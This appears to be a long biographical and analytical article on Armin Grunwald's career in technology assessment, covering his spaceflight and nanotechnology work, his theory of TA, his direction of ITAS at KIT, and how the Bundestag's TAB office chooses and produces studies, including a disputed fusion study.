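# Armin Grunwald: from physics to technology assessment at KIT and the German Bundestag

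## From solid-state physics to the philosophy of technology

Armin Grunwald, born in Soest in 1960, is a German physicist and philosopher who works in technology assessment (TA), which studies the possible consequences of a technology to inform decisions about it. According to the curriculum vitae in DeGEval's *Prof. Dr. Armin Grunwald*, he has headed the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe since 1999. Since 2002 he has also run the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which advises the federal parliament, and since 2007 he has held a chair at the philosophy institute of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), which includes ITAS. In 2021 he joined the German Ethics Council, the independent body that advises government and parliament on ethical questions.

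In *Arbeitsteilige Technikgestaltung und verteilte Beratung*, Grunwald (2001) described TA in terms he thought most of the field's rival factions could accept. In his description, the purpose of TA is to recognise a technology's potential early and use it better, and to recognise its risks early enough to prevent or manage them.

Each criterion added to a technology assessment (TA) gives a parliament more information but makes an overall verdict harder to reach. Diesel from rapeseed is an example. In the early 1990s European farmers had to take land out of food production but could grow fuel crops on it. Kernforschungszentrum Karlsruhe's *TA-Datenbank-Nachrichten* (1993), a newsletter for TA researchers, compared several studies of the idea. The fuel yielded about 1.78 units of energy for every unit used to make it. When Germany's environment agency included the nitrous oxide that escapes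 from fertilised fields, the climate advantage over ordinary diesel fell from about 60 per cent to between 20 and 25 per cent, though critics thought the agency's emission figures too high. TA also considers economic, social and international effects. Idle British farmland could have supplied some 6 per cent of the country's diesel, but a trade agreement between the United States and the European Community limited the use of the leftover rapeseed meal as animal feed, which cut the usable potential to about a quarter of that. The environmental benefits, converted into money, came to a few pfennigs a litre, far too little to make the fuel competitive.

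The US Congress created the first institution for technology assessment, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972 to give legislators technical expertise of their own. By the early 1990s, about 200 scientists worked there on a budget of more than 20 million dollars. European countries followed from the mid-1980s with much smaller offices, several of them organized quite differently, and the Bundestag opened its own in 1990. Congress closed the US office in 1995.

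Grunwald studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Münster and Cologne, according to IRMA's short biography, *Armin Grunwald*. The DeGEval document dates his physics diploma to 1984, while *Armin Grunwald*, a profile on the events site of a Lisbon university, dates it to 1983. He worked as a research assistant at Cologne until 1987, when he took his doctorate there with a thesis in theoretical solid-state physics, which derives the properties of crystals and other solids from the behaviour of their atoms and electrons. For the next four years he was a systems specialist in software engineering at Systems Research Laboratories in Cologne, according to the German Ethics Council's *Armin Grunwald*. During that time he also completed his studies in mathematics and philosophy, and in 1991 he passed the first state examination, the usual German qualification for future schoolteachers.

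### Testing the case for human spaceflight

That same year Grunwald joined the space systems analysis department of the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Systems analysts compare the purposes, costs and alternatives of whole programmes and leave the design of components to others. The federal research ministry was funding SAPHIR there, a TA of human spaceflight. *Technikfolgenbeurteilung der Bemannten Raumfahrt* (Gethmann, Janich and colleagues 1993) was the project's final report, with 660 pages and nine authors, including Grunwald. Carl Friedrich Gethmann and Peter Janich were philosophers from the universities of Essen and Marburg. Grunwald called this kind of collaboration between engineers, scientists and philosophers a novelty in his summary for Kernforschungszentrum Karlsruhe's newsletter.

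Two earlier assessments, of the planned Sänger space transporter and of Germany's crewed D-missions, had faced the question of why people should fly into space at all. Grunwald complained that both had merely listed the familiar arguments. The SAPHIR team wanted to find out what each argument proved and how far it applied. They collected the existing justifications and sorted them into economic, scientific, political and cultural ones, plus those that appealed to future uses.

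The team found the economic and scientific arguments for human spaceflight weak. It warned against overrating spin-offs, the commercial products that come from space programmes. Much research in weightlessness did not need a crew. Some did, especially medical research, but much of that served to improve human spaceflight, so using it to justify human spaceflight would be circular. The remaining research was a small part of each discipline, too small to justify the cost of sending people, though scientists might sensibly use a station that existed for other reasons.

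Germans argued about human spaceflight almost entirely in these economic and scientific terms, so Grunwald was not surprised that the opponents seemed to be winning. He wrote that limiting the debate to these two kinds of reason was arbitrary and came from too narrow an idea of what can count as rational. Other spacefaring countries, he noted, also used political and cultural arguments. Putting people in orbit had clearly had a political effect during the Cold War, though mostly in ways he found ethically dubious, and he thought broad international cooperation could put that effect to better use. His cultural arguments were that exploring space is a human experience and that seeing the whole Earth from outside gives new meaning to the idea of humanity as a community with one fate.

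The future uses were satellites that would supply the Earth with solar energy, the import of raw materials from space, and the settlement or exploration of Mars. The argument was that anyone who wanted to keep these possibilities open, or even to judge them properly, would first have to learn how people can live and work in orbit for long periods, which requires a crewed station. This should be a research station rather than the all-purpose infrastructure of earlier plans. Because the purposes concern all of humanity, as many states as possible should share the work, and Europe had no reason to seek autonomy in the field.

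Grunwald, Fromm and Sax (1994) brought the argument to an international readership with *Seeking Justifications for Human Spaceflight*, published in the journal *Space Policy*. They added political advantages to scientific and economic progress as benefits widely recognised as insufficient to justify human spaceflight. The remaining justifications were grand visions of resources and exploration, which presented a dilemma because such projects may look attractive but carry many grave uncertainties and risks. They concluded that it was still reasonable to keep the option of human spaceflight open, since people in space might help to solve the impending energy crisis, a probable major problem of the coming century.

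This argument treats a remote option as a kind of insurance, worth keeping only if the chance of needing it and the value it would then have outweigh the yearly cost. The paper acknowledged that the technological and economic questions could not yet be answered. Most research in weightlessness had failed the test of whether machines could do the job without a crew, and the same test applies to solar satellites.

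In *But What Is the True Rationale for Human Spaceflight*, published in the same issue, Pike (1994) objected to the whole search for useful purposes. He argued that space programmes thrive only when non-material cultural and political forces drive them, and he took the cooperation between the United States and Russia as the model. His view is closer to the SAPHIR summary of 1993 than to the paper he was criticising. He was also explaining what keeps programmes going, while Grunwald and his colleagues had asked what would justify them, and a programme can survive without being justified, or the reverse.

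Grunwald published two more papers in 1994. One, in *Project Appraisal* (Grunwald 1994), treated the debate about human spaceflight as a case of normative help with decisions. The other, in a journal for the philosophy of science, dealt with the problems of prediction and quantification in TA. The spaceflight study had run into both problems. Nobody could forecast whether solar satellites would ever be profitable, and there is no common unit for comparing the sight of the Earth from orbit with the price of a space station. In the book review *Technikfolgenabschätzung impliziert notwendigerweise Laienbeteiligung. Wirklich?* (2000), he counted the idea of TA as a supplier of forecasts among the field's older, scientistic errors, because it excludes ethics by definition.

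### Rational technology assessment

In 1996 Grunwald became deputy director of the European Academy in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, south of Bonn, under its director, Gethmann. The state of Rhineland-Palatinate and DLR had founded the academy as a non-profit company to study the consequences of scientific and technological developments. Most of its work was done by temporary project groups, in which scholars from several disciplines discussed a question over a few years and published a joint study with recommendations. The academy also held conferences. *Ethik in der Technikgestaltung*, which Grunwald edited with Stephan Saupe, came out of a meeting on the ethics of technical action in October 1997, according to a review by Banse (2000).

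During these years Grunwald also qualified formally as a philosopher, completing his habilitation in philosophy at Marburg in 1998. The habilitation is the German post-doctoral qualification for teaching a subject at a university, usually earned with a second major research work after the doctorate. In 2000 the Munich publisher Fink brought out his *Handeln und Planen* ("Action and Planning"). ITAS's *Publications* (2024), the full list of his writings, records the book as a monograph and does not connect it with the habilitation, though the close dates suggest a link.

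The book's central claim is that action needs planning. In technology, this means that people reach a purpose through a chain of actions. For example, someone who wants to cross a river has a bridge planned, has it built, and then uses it. A dispute about a technology is therefore largely a dispute about a plan, and people can examine a plan, including its purposes, before construction begins. A 1998 article addressed the related problem of "prediscursive agreement", which is what people must already share in order to argue with each other.

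*Rationale Technikfolgenbeurteilung* (1999), the volume Grunwald edited on the academy's approach, sets out how such an examination should proceed. The title uses *Beurteilung* (judgement) instead of the usual *Abschätzung* (estimation). "Rational" describes how experts reach the judgement. They consult one another, give reasons, and look for criteria they can defend as valid for everyone, regardless of how opinion is currently divided.

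The approach rests on a distinction between acceptance, which is the fact of how many people now put up with a technology, and acceptability, which is the normative question of whether they would have good reason to. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that society should give up a technology that frightens people, because the fear is real whether or not the danger is. Ott (1999), in a review of *Rationale Technikfolgenbeurteilung*, noted that on Grunwald's distinction this argument would probably count as logically defective, since it judges the technology directly from the fact that people do not accept it.

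Konrad Ott, a philosopher who worked on ethics and TA, sympathized with the project but had several doubts. He noted that supporters of participatory TA, in which citizens deliberate alongside experts, can adopt the same rule that arguments must hold for everyone, and recruit a wider circle of participants because groups of experts have their own biases. Grunwald had accused the participatory camp of a naturalistic fallacy, deriving what ought to be from what a group of people happens to agree on. Ott replied that one could make nearly the same charge against the results of an expert consultation. He also doubted that the concept would suit parliamentary TA.

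Ott and Barbara Skorupinski then generalised the objection, arguing that TA necessarily involves value judgements and therefore laypeople. They started from the premise that a risk is acceptable, in principle, only with the free and informed consent of those it may harm. If they are right, an assessment by experts alone is either bad TA or not TA.

In his review of their book, Grunwald agreed that TA is impossible without evaluation, but denied that every value judgement calls for a debate about values. He gave everyday examples, such as an engineer choosing between iron and aluminium for a component, a manager comparing two production plants, and an authority ruling on an application for a chemical works. These people work within an existing framework of norms. Grunwald called such situations "business as usual" and set four conditions for them. The framework must cover the values at stake,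 the people involved must understand it in the same way, those affected must accept it as a basis for the decision, and people in the field must actually follow it. When all four hold, assessors can take their values from the framework and move on to assessing the consequences.

Grunwald anticipated the objection that only those affected may say whether a case is business as usual. That would be consistent, he wrote, but a society that kept reopening its norms would come to a standstill. He admitted that experts will sometimes overlook an ethical problem, and gave the example of the failed attempt to win acceptance for nuclear power with "objective" risk studies. The frameworks also change. The first test-tube baby caused an uproar in 1978, but two decades later most people took the procedure for granted. He therefore thought that whether laypeople should take part had to be decided case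 by case.

This reply succeeds against the word "necessarily", since nobody needs a citizens' forum to choose between iron and aluminium. It is less convincing as a defence of the expert group, because two of the four conditions concern what people in fact accept and follow, and professors cannot settle that by arguing among themselves. Grunwald also conceded that taking values from existing social agreement is, strictly speaking, an inference from "is" to "ought". He now called this inference indispensable and, within limits, even reasonable, though a year earlier he had criticised the participatory camp for much the same inference.

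## Directing ITAS and developing a theory of technology assessment

Grunwald became head of ITAS on 1 October 1999. Some of his opponents in an earlier dispute had come from the institute, including Gotthard Bechmann, one of the sociologists who disagreed with Gethmann's view that people can argue rationally about values. Grunwald and Giovanni Frigo, an ethicist at ITAS, discuss the dispute in *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (2026), in which Frigo interviews Grunwald about his career and ideas. Grunwald remembered the dispute as useful because it had shown him the blind spots of both disciplines.

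### An institute in the Helmholtz Association

ITAS had had its name for only four years when Grunwald became director, but it grew out of a study group for systems research that Helmut Krauch set up in Heidelberg in 1958. According to ITAS, one division of the group moved to the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in 1975 under Herbert Paschen, who headed a department of applied systems analysis there from 1977. The department ran the Bundestag's technology assessment office from the start and became ITAS in 1995. Paschen retired in June 1998, and his deputy, Reinhard Coenen, ran the institute for the fifteen months until Grunwald arrived.

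Roughly 30 people worked at ITAS in 1995. On its thirtieth anniversary, ITAS recalled that many people at the time thought of TA as mere worrying and that few scientists took it seriously. By 2025 the institute had more than 150 researchers, and in early 2026 KIT reported around 170 employees there. Some of the growth came in 2012, when ITAS absorbed a department that studied how materials flow through industry. That year the institute also moved from the research campus outside Karlsruhe to a former bank in the city centre.

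The range of subjects studied at ITAS also grew. KIT's *Press Release 140/2015* (2015) described teams of philosophers, engineers, sociologists, economists and natural scientists studying questions as different as the life-cycle balance of algae fuel and the appeal of online participation in parliament. Since 2005 ITAS has coordinated a group of institutes that advises the European Parliament. In 2012 it started what it calls Germany's first real-world lab, in which researchers work with residents to make an existing district of Karlsruhe more sustainable. More recently ITAS has listed about a dozen research groups, on subjects including radioactive waste, mobility, the bioeconomy and the philosophy of engineering. Its projects in summer 2026 dealt with power grids, municipal heating and the effect of automated moderation on hate speech, according to ITAS (2026).

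Much of ITAS's funding comes from the Helmholtz Association, Germany's largest research organisation, to which KIT belongs. Helmholtz funds research through multi-year programmes that often involve several research centres. ITAS contributes to two of them, Energy System Design and Engineering Digital Futures, where it studies how technology and society change together. The programmes set a broad field, but Grunwald and Frigo say the basic funding leaves the institute a lot of freedom to choose its own questions within that field.

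Grunwald was also scientific spokesman of an earlier Helmholtz programme, Technology, Innovation and Society, according to DeGEval. He and two colleagues edited a 2017 volume of findings from ENERGY-TRANS, a Helmholtz alliance on Germany's energy transition. A 2011 volume brought together producers and users of energy scenarios.

The rest of the work comes from clients and outside funders, whose interests can conflict with the institute's independence. Grunwald's rule is that clients may choose the question, but only the researchers decide how to answer it. The staff agree that ITAS must not come to depend on private companies, for example by accepting huge projects from carmakers. Grunwald recalled several conflicts with members of the Bundestag and other institute directors at KIT, and concluded from them that it is better to refuse a doubtful project early than to accept it and hope it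 improves. Around 2000, when the federal research ministry renamed its TA activities "Innovation and Technology Analyses", the head of the Karlsruhe research centre recommended that ITAS also add "innovation" to its name, but Grunwald kept the old name.

Grunwald acknowledged that public funding brings a subtler pressure. An institute that wants to influence parliaments and ministries has to belong to "the system", which makes it harder to attack the system's basic convictions, such as the belief in economic growth. Researchers who fear for their funding may censor themselves. Their fear has some basis, since the TA academy in Stuttgart, then the field's leading institution in Germany, closed in the early 2000s.

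### From Freiburg to a philosophy chair in Karlsruhe

Grunwald's first professorship came with the directorship. From 1999 to 2007 he was professor of technology assessment and systems analysis at the University of Freiburg, according to TAB's *Porträt Armin Grunwald*, and he belonged to its faculty of applied sciences. In 2007 he moved to the chair of philosophy and ethics of technology at the university in Karlsruhe, which merged with the research centre two years later to form KIT.

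The chair connects ITAS with students and doctoral candidates, whom a research institute does not have by itself. Hochschule Offenburg's *From Adjunct Professor to Full Professor* (2026) reports, for example, that Tobias Kopp completed his doctorate at ITAS under Grunwald's supervision, with a dissertation on trust in technology and the language used about robots that work alongside people. KIT also teaches TA to undergraduates. It began as a minor, and since 2025 students in several bachelor's programmes have been able to take it as a major.

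### Advising before anyone can know

Grunwald's theory of TA begins with the people who ask for advice. Politicians and engineers want guidance while a decision is still open, so an assessor cannot wait until the consequences are visible. The British scholar David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma. A technology is easy to steer early on, when nobody knows reliably where it will lead. By the time people know more, they have put so much money and effort into it that they can hardly change course.

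Grunwald argued in a 2010 paper on nanotechnology that the dilemma, which would make TA impossible if taken literally, was exaggerated, and Grunwald and Frigo return to the point. He thinks the choice between "too early" and "too late" is false because real assessments always take place somewhere in between. Assessors have to fit their methods to how much is known, which changes as a technology develops.

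Nanotechnology, which works with matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, was Grunwald's main test case. In the early 2000s, members of parliament in Britain and Germany wanted to know what to expect from it. An environmental impact assessment, which authorities can require before approving a new factory, needs data solid enough to survive a challenge in court. For nanotechnology there were almost no data, and nobody knew which products would come of it, so neither this kind of assessment nor an ordinary risk assessment was possible. Politicians did have stories about the future, some of which promised something close to paradise.

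An adviser cannot choose the most accurate story about the future, because there are no data from the future to compare it with. Researchers instead use models and theories from economics or engineering, which depend on assumptions about what people will do. Grunwald's early doubts about prediction grew over the years, but he came to see the uncertainty as an advantage, because people can still shape an open future. In another interview, WiHoforschung's *Developing options for shaping technological development processes*, he said that he was more interested in policy options than in forecasts, which can be used to force society to adapt. He also thought that options were better for a democracy.

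Vision assessment examines the stories themselves. Grunwald edited a book on it with the Dutch political scientist John Grin in 2000, and he developed the approach further from about 2005, during the debate on nanotechnology. Like the rest of his theory, it relies on the idea that a good result in TA has the form of an if/then chain. The assessor is an expert on the link between the two parts, but society should decide democratically whether to bring about the "if".

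The promise that tiny machines will one day travel through the bloodstream and repair diseased cells holds only if engineers can build them, the body tolerates them, someone can pay for them, and people want medicine to go that far. Chemists and doctors can say something about the first two conditions, but the third depends on economic guesses and the fourth is a question of values. Separating the conditions lets a critic attack one without rejecting the whole vision, and lets a politician see which parts rest on evidence. The assessor also asks who is spreading the vision and what it is meant to achieve now, such as more research funding. Assessors can compare competing visions this way even though nobody knows which will come true.

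Sometimes the exercise yields very little knowledge about the future, because almost every condition is a guess. For these cases Grunwald developed hermeneutic TA, named after the theory of interpretation. He set it out in a 2014 article and a 2016 book, *The Hermeneutic Side of Responsible Research and Innovation*. The assessor asks what people take the technology to mean, and why, instead of what it will do. A story about the year 2050 is evidence of the hopes and fears of the people who tell it, even if it contains no knowledge about 2050.

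Grunwald and Julliard (2007) asked in the title of a paper whether nanotechnology was a step towards "understanding human beings as technology". Toxicology cannot answer that question, which does not depend on whether machines in the bloodstream ever work. If people get used to talking about cells as factories and molecules as motors, they may start to think of the body as a device with faults to correct, and this could affect how they judge illness or disability long before any product exists. Grunwald found similar questions in other fields. The debate on human enhancement, the use of technology to improve healthy people, depended on what counts as an improvement and what human nature is. A study for the Bundestag on care robots raised the question of what society understands by good care.

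He called this early work "explorative philosophy". Its modest aims were to clarify the terms, find out what is really new about a technology and identify what is at stake. As knowledge accumulates, other methods replace it. Grunwald expects TA to offer specific alternatives on concrete questions of regulation, consumer protection and labelling, such as whether manufacturers should use nanoparticles to keep food fresh. Assessors can now also assess the environmental effects of individual nanoproducts, which was impossible twenty years ago.

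The debate on nanotechnology also changed his view of his own earlier work. He told Frigo that the rational TA of the 1990s had underestimated how thoroughly knowledge, values and attitudes to the future are mixed up in arguments about technology. An optimist and a pessimist may share values and facts and still disagree. He has not used the term "rational TA" for at least ten years, partly because it suggested that everyone else's approach was irrational. More recently he has extended the hermeneutic approach to scenarios from computer models, which look more factual than stories about nanomachines but also depend on the modellers' assumptions.

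### Who has to take part

His view of public participation continued to change. In 2004 he was still publishing a "sceptical analysis" of whether participation makes decisions about technology more legitimate. In *Technology Assessment in Practice and Theory* (2019), his main theoretical book in English, he made inclusion one of the three elements every TA must have. The others are anticipation and the management of complexity, which means deciding which of the countless possible consequences are relevant. He now says a round table of philosophers cannot replace participation on moral questions. This is close to what Ott and Skorupinski argued against him around 2000, though Grunwald maintains that he never fully shared his allies' rejection of participatory TA.

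Grunwald has a practical reason for the change, because assessors must decide which consequences are relevant. In a conversation with ARRTI, KIT's academy for responsible research, teaching and innovation, he pointed out that they often cannot tell in advance which ones will matter. They can collect evidence about the likely consequences, but it becomes clear only later for whom a consequence is relevant and why. Experts who choose alone which consequences to assess may therefore leave out those that affect other people most.

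Grunwald illustrates the importance of inclusion with a hypothetical dictator who commissions a study of surveillance systems. The study compares the products on the market, looks for side effects and makes sure that opponents cannot hack the systems. Even if its methods were flawless, Grunwald would not accept it as TA, because it excludes the people under surveillance and leaves the purpose unexamined. He thus builds democratic values into the definition of TA, so it is less neutral than the one he proposed in 2001 as common ground for the field's factions.

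### Do visions deserve the attention?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised the best-known objection to work on distant technologies. He complained that ethicists imagine a barely possible technology (the "if") and go on to discuss the moral problems it would cause (the "then"), which leads readers to regard the technology as on its way. In his view, this promotes a fantasy and takes time away from more urgent problems. Urueña (2022) tested these criticisms against four ways of anticipating the future and found that Nordmann had not recognised how varied these practices are.

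Grunwald's work partly answers Nordmann's worry about the weak "if". Vision assessment is meant to expose it, and hermeneutic TA does not treat the vision as a forecast. The two men's views were fairly close in the end, and in 2023 they edited a book on hermeneutics and technology with Martin Sand.

But the worry about publicity remains, and Grunwald's account of TA's influence strengthens it. When Frigo asked how a neutral adviser can make a difference, Grunwald answered that TA has an effect as soon as it raises a question or puts a subject on the agenda. If a study of power cuts has this effect, a study of nanomachines must have it too. He accepted this in a 2017 article, which extended the responsibility of TA to the meanings that pictures of the future give to new technologies. This gives assessors a reason to be careful, but no way to decide which visions to leave alone. The best argument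 for examining a vision is that its promoters will spread it anyway, but that applies only to visions that already have an audience.

Another doubt is whether reflection on the meaning of being human helps a minister who has to decide next month whether to fund a research programme. Grunwald concedes much of this. He says that the more speculative the consequences are, the less an assessment can guide concrete political decisions, and that explorative philosophy only prepares for later stages. That makes its value hard to check. He credits the early studies of nanotechnology with preparing today's assessments of nanoproducts, but toxicologists might have developed those without help from philosophers. He does not offer a comparison with a similar technology that nobody had interpreted in advance, which a fair test would need.

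Grunwald himself raises the problem of speed. His answer to Collingridge assumes a period between too early and too late in which assessors can work. Digital technology and global competition are shortening that period, while careful analysis and public debate take as long as ever. He fears that if development keeps accelerating, TA could always arrive too late and the dilemma would be real after all, though he describes this as a danger, not a prediction.

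### Retirement and the advertised chair

Grunwald has sometimes shared the leadership of ITAS. Michael Decker became second head of the institute in October 2014 and a year later took charge of the KIT division that includes ITAS. Constanze Scherz has been a deputy head since 2016. Grunwald will retire in 2027.

In early 2026 KIT advertised a permanent professorship at ITAS, with applications due by 18 March. A listing on the job site Nejo gives the post's title as *Technikfolgenabschätzung und Technikgestaltung*, the assessment and shaping of technology. The new professor is to develop TA at KIT, play a central part in the two Helmholtz programmes and continue the institute's policy advice. These duties overlap with Grunwald's, and the timing fits his retirement, but KIT did not say that the new professor would succeed him or direct ITAS.

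The institute's July 2026 newsletter reported new staff and completed doctorates but no change of leadership. It also listed several new publications by Grunwald, including a paper with Jan Grossarth on stories that present technology as tragedy.

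## How the Bundestag's technology assessment office works under Grunwald

Since 2002 Grunwald has also headed TAB, the Bundestag's technology assessment (TA) office in Berlin. TAB does parliamentary TA, meaning that the Bundestag commissions its studies and receives them first. ITAS, the Karlsruhe institute Grunwald directs, runs the office under contract, so as its director he answers to parliament for TAB's results.

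### The contract

The Bundestag took sixteen years to agree to this arrangement. The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), then in opposition, proposed an assessment office in 1973, and two study commissions worked on the idea in the 1980s. According to TAB's *About us*, the parties still disagreed in 1989 about how to set it up. The Social Democrats proposed a unit of about 15 people inside the Bundestag, and the Greens a foundation led by members of parliament and outside experts. The governing CDU/CSU and the liberal FDP wanted to hire an outside research institution, and they had the majority.

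The first contract, signed in August 1990, covered a three-year pilot. Since then the Bundestag has put the work out to tender every five years or so, and KIT or its predecessor has always kept it, with changing partners. The current partners include IZT, a Berlin institute for futures studies, and iit, an innovation institute within the company VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik, both of which joined in 2013. KIT (2018) reported that the research committee had renewed the contract unanimously, and KIT's *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2023) announced another unanimous renewal, until 31 August 2028. The budget was about 2.6 million euros a year both times, although prices had risen considerably in between. It pays for a team of ten researchers, the partners' work and reports by outside experts.

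Grunwald (2026), in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, describes TAB as neither part of the Bundestag nor an independent institution. KIT appoints the head in consultation with the committee. The contract makes the head responsible for the office's scientific independence and neutrality, and KIT's leadership may not give him instructions in this role. Grunwald says this stops KIT from using TAB to lobby for itself, which is a sensible precaution because KIT develops many of the technologies TAB assesses. The Bundestag cannot give him instructions about the findings either.

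Parliament decides what TAB studies, whether to accept each report, and which institution runs the office. Grunwald credits the regular tenders with keeping TAB flexible. They also give parliament some power over the institute that runs TAB, which needs approval from every party once in five years and so has a reason not to offend any of them.

### From a proposal to a printed paper

The Bundestag's rules of procedure put the research committee in charge of TAB. The committee forms a rapporteur group with one member from each parliamentary group. The rapporteurs usually meet monthly and prepare all decisions about TAB's work. About every 18 months, all committees and parliamentary groups may propose topics. They usually submit 40 to 50 proposals for about twelve places. TAB comments on whether each proposal is feasible and drafts a programme, the rapporteurs negotiate over it, and the committee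 adopts it by consensus.

The committee chooses topics by consensus, although most parliamentary decisions need only a majority. Grunwald defends this exception by pointing out that in Germany the governing parties have a majority in every committee, so they could otherwise suppress the opposition's topics. A consensus rule gives everyone a veto, which could block a minority's topic just as easily. It probably protects minorities because the committee approves a whole list at once, and a group that gets nothing can hold up everyone else's topics.

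Once the committee has chosen a topic, TAB's researchers review what is known and propose questions for outside experts. The committee must also approve the experts' commissions. The researchers evaluate the expert reports, often discuss interim results at workshops, and write their own report, which usually ends with several policy options. The rapporteurs comment on this report and recommend whether to accept it. Acceptance again requires consensus, but it means only that TAB has done what parliament commissioned, and the political debate about the content comes afterwards.

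### The fusion study

Nuclear fusion releases energy by merging light atomic nuclei, as happens in the sun. In December 2022 researchers in California obtained more energy from a fusion reaction than their lasers had put into the fuel, and public interest rose sharply. The committee held a hearing in September 2023, mainly about the opportunities fusion offered and how to fund them. It then asked TAB to find out what was still missing.

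The result was the Deutscher Bundestag's *Auf dem Weg zu einem möglichen Kernfusionskraftwerk* (2024), the first study in a new short format called TA-Kompakt. Its author was the TAB researcher Reinhard Grünwald, not the director, Armin Grunwald. He had ten working weeks and relied on the scientific literature and interviews with ten experts. An earlier TAB report on fusion, which Armin Grunwald co-wrote in 2002, had more material to draw on. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Gutachten im Auftrag des Bundestages* (2002) noted that the TAB report drew largely on a commissioned report by a Swiss engineering firm.

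Grunwald assumed that physicists would soon master the plasma, the extremely hot gas in which fusion takes place, and asked what else a power plant needs. Tritium, a rare form of hydrogen used as fuel, is so scarce that plants would have to breed more of it than they use, with technology that hardly anyone has tested. Size is another problem, because according to one estimate he cited, a plant half as large would cost 44 per cent less but produce only a quarter of the power, making each unit of electricity 2.24 times as expensive. Fusion would also fit badly into a grid full of solar and wind power, which needs backup plants that are cheap to build and quick to adjust, because fusion plants will be expensive.

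According to the study, fusion will arrive too late to help clean up Germany's energy supply if the country meets its climate targets. Fusion plants could be widely available from the middle of the century at the earliest, while Germany wants to reach net zero emissions by 2045, and its energy sector is changing faster than industry or transport. Fusion has better prospects, the study adds, in a world that acts slowly on climate or needs far more energy. In its activity report for 2024 and 2025, TAB (2026) left out the condition that Germany meets its targets and stated that no relevant contribution from fusion to the energy transition or climate targets was in sight.

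The committee accepted the study on 4 December 2024. TAB published it on 9 January 2025, during an election campaign in which the CDU/CSU and the FDP were promoting fusion. TAB's *Towards a possible fusion power plant* lists about twenty press reports, many of them on how far off a working plant is. Clean Energy Wire highlighted the problem with the grid in its headline, *Nuclear fusion cannot balance fluctuating renewables*.

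Physicists objected the next day. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Critical remarks on the current TAB report on nuclear fusion* (2025) listed several errors. For example, the study had applied the radiation damage expected in a replaceable inner layer to the lifetime of the whole reactor. It had also compared the damage that superconducting magnets can withstand with the load on the reactor's inner wall, although the magnets receive a dose at least 100,000 times smaller. The institute had first seen the text on 6 December, two days after the committee accepted it, and complained that the author's only changes were to correct one passage and add a footnote to another.

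The institute has a stake in the subject because it does fusion research, but these points can be checked. They weaken the chapter on materials but not the finding on climate. The institute's director, Sibylle Günter, also expected fusion power early in the second half of the century, though she thought a first plant could run about 20 years after the start of an ambitious programme. She disagreed more about the grid, arguing that fusion plants could make hydrogen when their electricity wasn't needed.

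The new federal government went ahead with fusion, and in October 2025 it sent parliament an action plan to build the world's first fusion power plant in Germany, with more than 2 billion euros in funding by 2029. The plan is partly consistent with the study, because it relies on renewables, storage and controllable power plants for the foreseeable future and treats fusion as a long-term option. However, ministers did not need TAB for this timing, since the European fusion roadmap gives much the same one.

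### Output and foresight

In 2024 and 2025, TAB completed eight full projects, six compact studies and 18 short trend profiles. The full projects covered recycled materials, early warning of crises, low-emission heavy industry, forests under climate stress, cybersecurity in the food supply, telemedicine, climate-friendly shipping, and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. The early election slowed the work with parliament. The committee reconvened in May 2025, but the rapporteurs did not resume their monthly meetings until September.

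The trend profiles come from horizon scanning, which TAB began in 2013 to spot new developments before anyone proposes a full study of them. Each is about ten pages long. Recent subjects include air taxis, transplants of pig organs and a floating spaceport in the North Sea.

In its newer foresight work, TAB looks for weaknesses in systems that everyone depends on. A precedent was its 2011 study of a long, widespread power cut, which concluded that many people would die within days. The pandemic and the Russian attack on Ukraine made such questions urgent, and in 2023 TAB introduced the Resilience Radar. TAB examines three kinds of infrastructure in each round. The first covered energy, food and transport, and the second covered education and research, health, and water. The rapporteurs have approved a plan up to 2028 that also includes space.

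Surveys this broad tend to repeat themselves, and TAB's summaries of five of the six reports mention cyberattacks or cyber risks. The Resilience Check is meant to go deeper. The rapporteurs choose one topic from a system. Experts then assess its weak points and develop scenarios up to 2050, from which TAB derives policy options. The first check, published in autumn 2025, recommended more efficient irrigation and new farming methods to cope with drought. The second deals with cybersecurity in research.

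### Studies of AI

TAB covers AI in all of its formats. A compact study on deepfakes, which TAB presented to the committee in December 2025, examined gaps in the law and possible responses through technology, government action and civil society. Another looked at the analysis of personnel data in public administration, where algorithms may discriminate against some employees. The trend profiles covered AI in football, the creative industries and the treatment of rare cancers, as well as "large action models", which operate software on a user's behalf.

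Parliament has also commissioned full projects on AI in education, decentralised power grids and biology. In August, König (2026) summarised the biology project in *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*. It covers the risk that research combining the two fields could help to spread biological weapons, and policy options while the evidence remains uncertain.

On 24 June 2026 the committee approved a new programme with three full projects and nine compact studies, drawn from about 50 proposals. TAB will carry it out by the end of 2027. The AI topics are the technology's effects on culture, the media and the humanities, its use in healthcare, the potential and risks of AI agents, and "Law as Code", a new form of law-making. Other studies will cover antibiotic resistance, microplastics, geothermal energy and research with both civilian and military uses. Six more topics will become short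 profiles. Full projects were still in the majority in 2024 and 2025.

TAB also uses AI in its own work. It has been testing generative tools for research and for organising material since 2024, and published guidelines for their use in 2025. When the rapporteurs discussed the guidelines, they were particularly interested in how TAB would protect its scientific integrity and independent judgement.

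### The case for neutrality

Grunwald has defended the division of labour between TAB and parliament for more than twenty years. In *Technology assessment at the German Bundestag*, Grunwald (2003) argued that members of parliament often cannot tell which assumptions an expert's claim depends on, and are helpless when one side brings an expert and the other a counter-expert. His answer was to "expertise" democracy in order to "democratise" expertise. If advisers explain why experts disagree, members can judge the arguments for themselves.

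In *Scientific independence as a constitutive part of parliamentary technology assessment*, Grunwald (2006) distinguished several meanings of "independence", including autonomy, value-neutrality, objectivity and impartiality, and used TAB to examine the strengths and limits of the demand for it. These distinctions matter in practice because an office can take orders from nobody and still be biased, or treat all parties fairly without being free of values.

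In the 2026 article, Grunwald builds on the philosophers John Dewey and Jürgen Habermas. In a technocracy, experts decide. In the opposite model, decisionism, politicians decide and use experts only to carry out their decisions. Habermas proposed a third, "pragmatist" model, in which politicians ask scientists for what they need, scientists advise them, and the public ideally has the last word. Grunwald prefers this model because people disagree about what would make a future good, so science cannot calculate the best one. Scientists should therefore supply knowledge and options, and elected members should evaluate them and decide. He borrows the image of a map to describe the scientists' role, which is to show the possible routes without choosing the destination.

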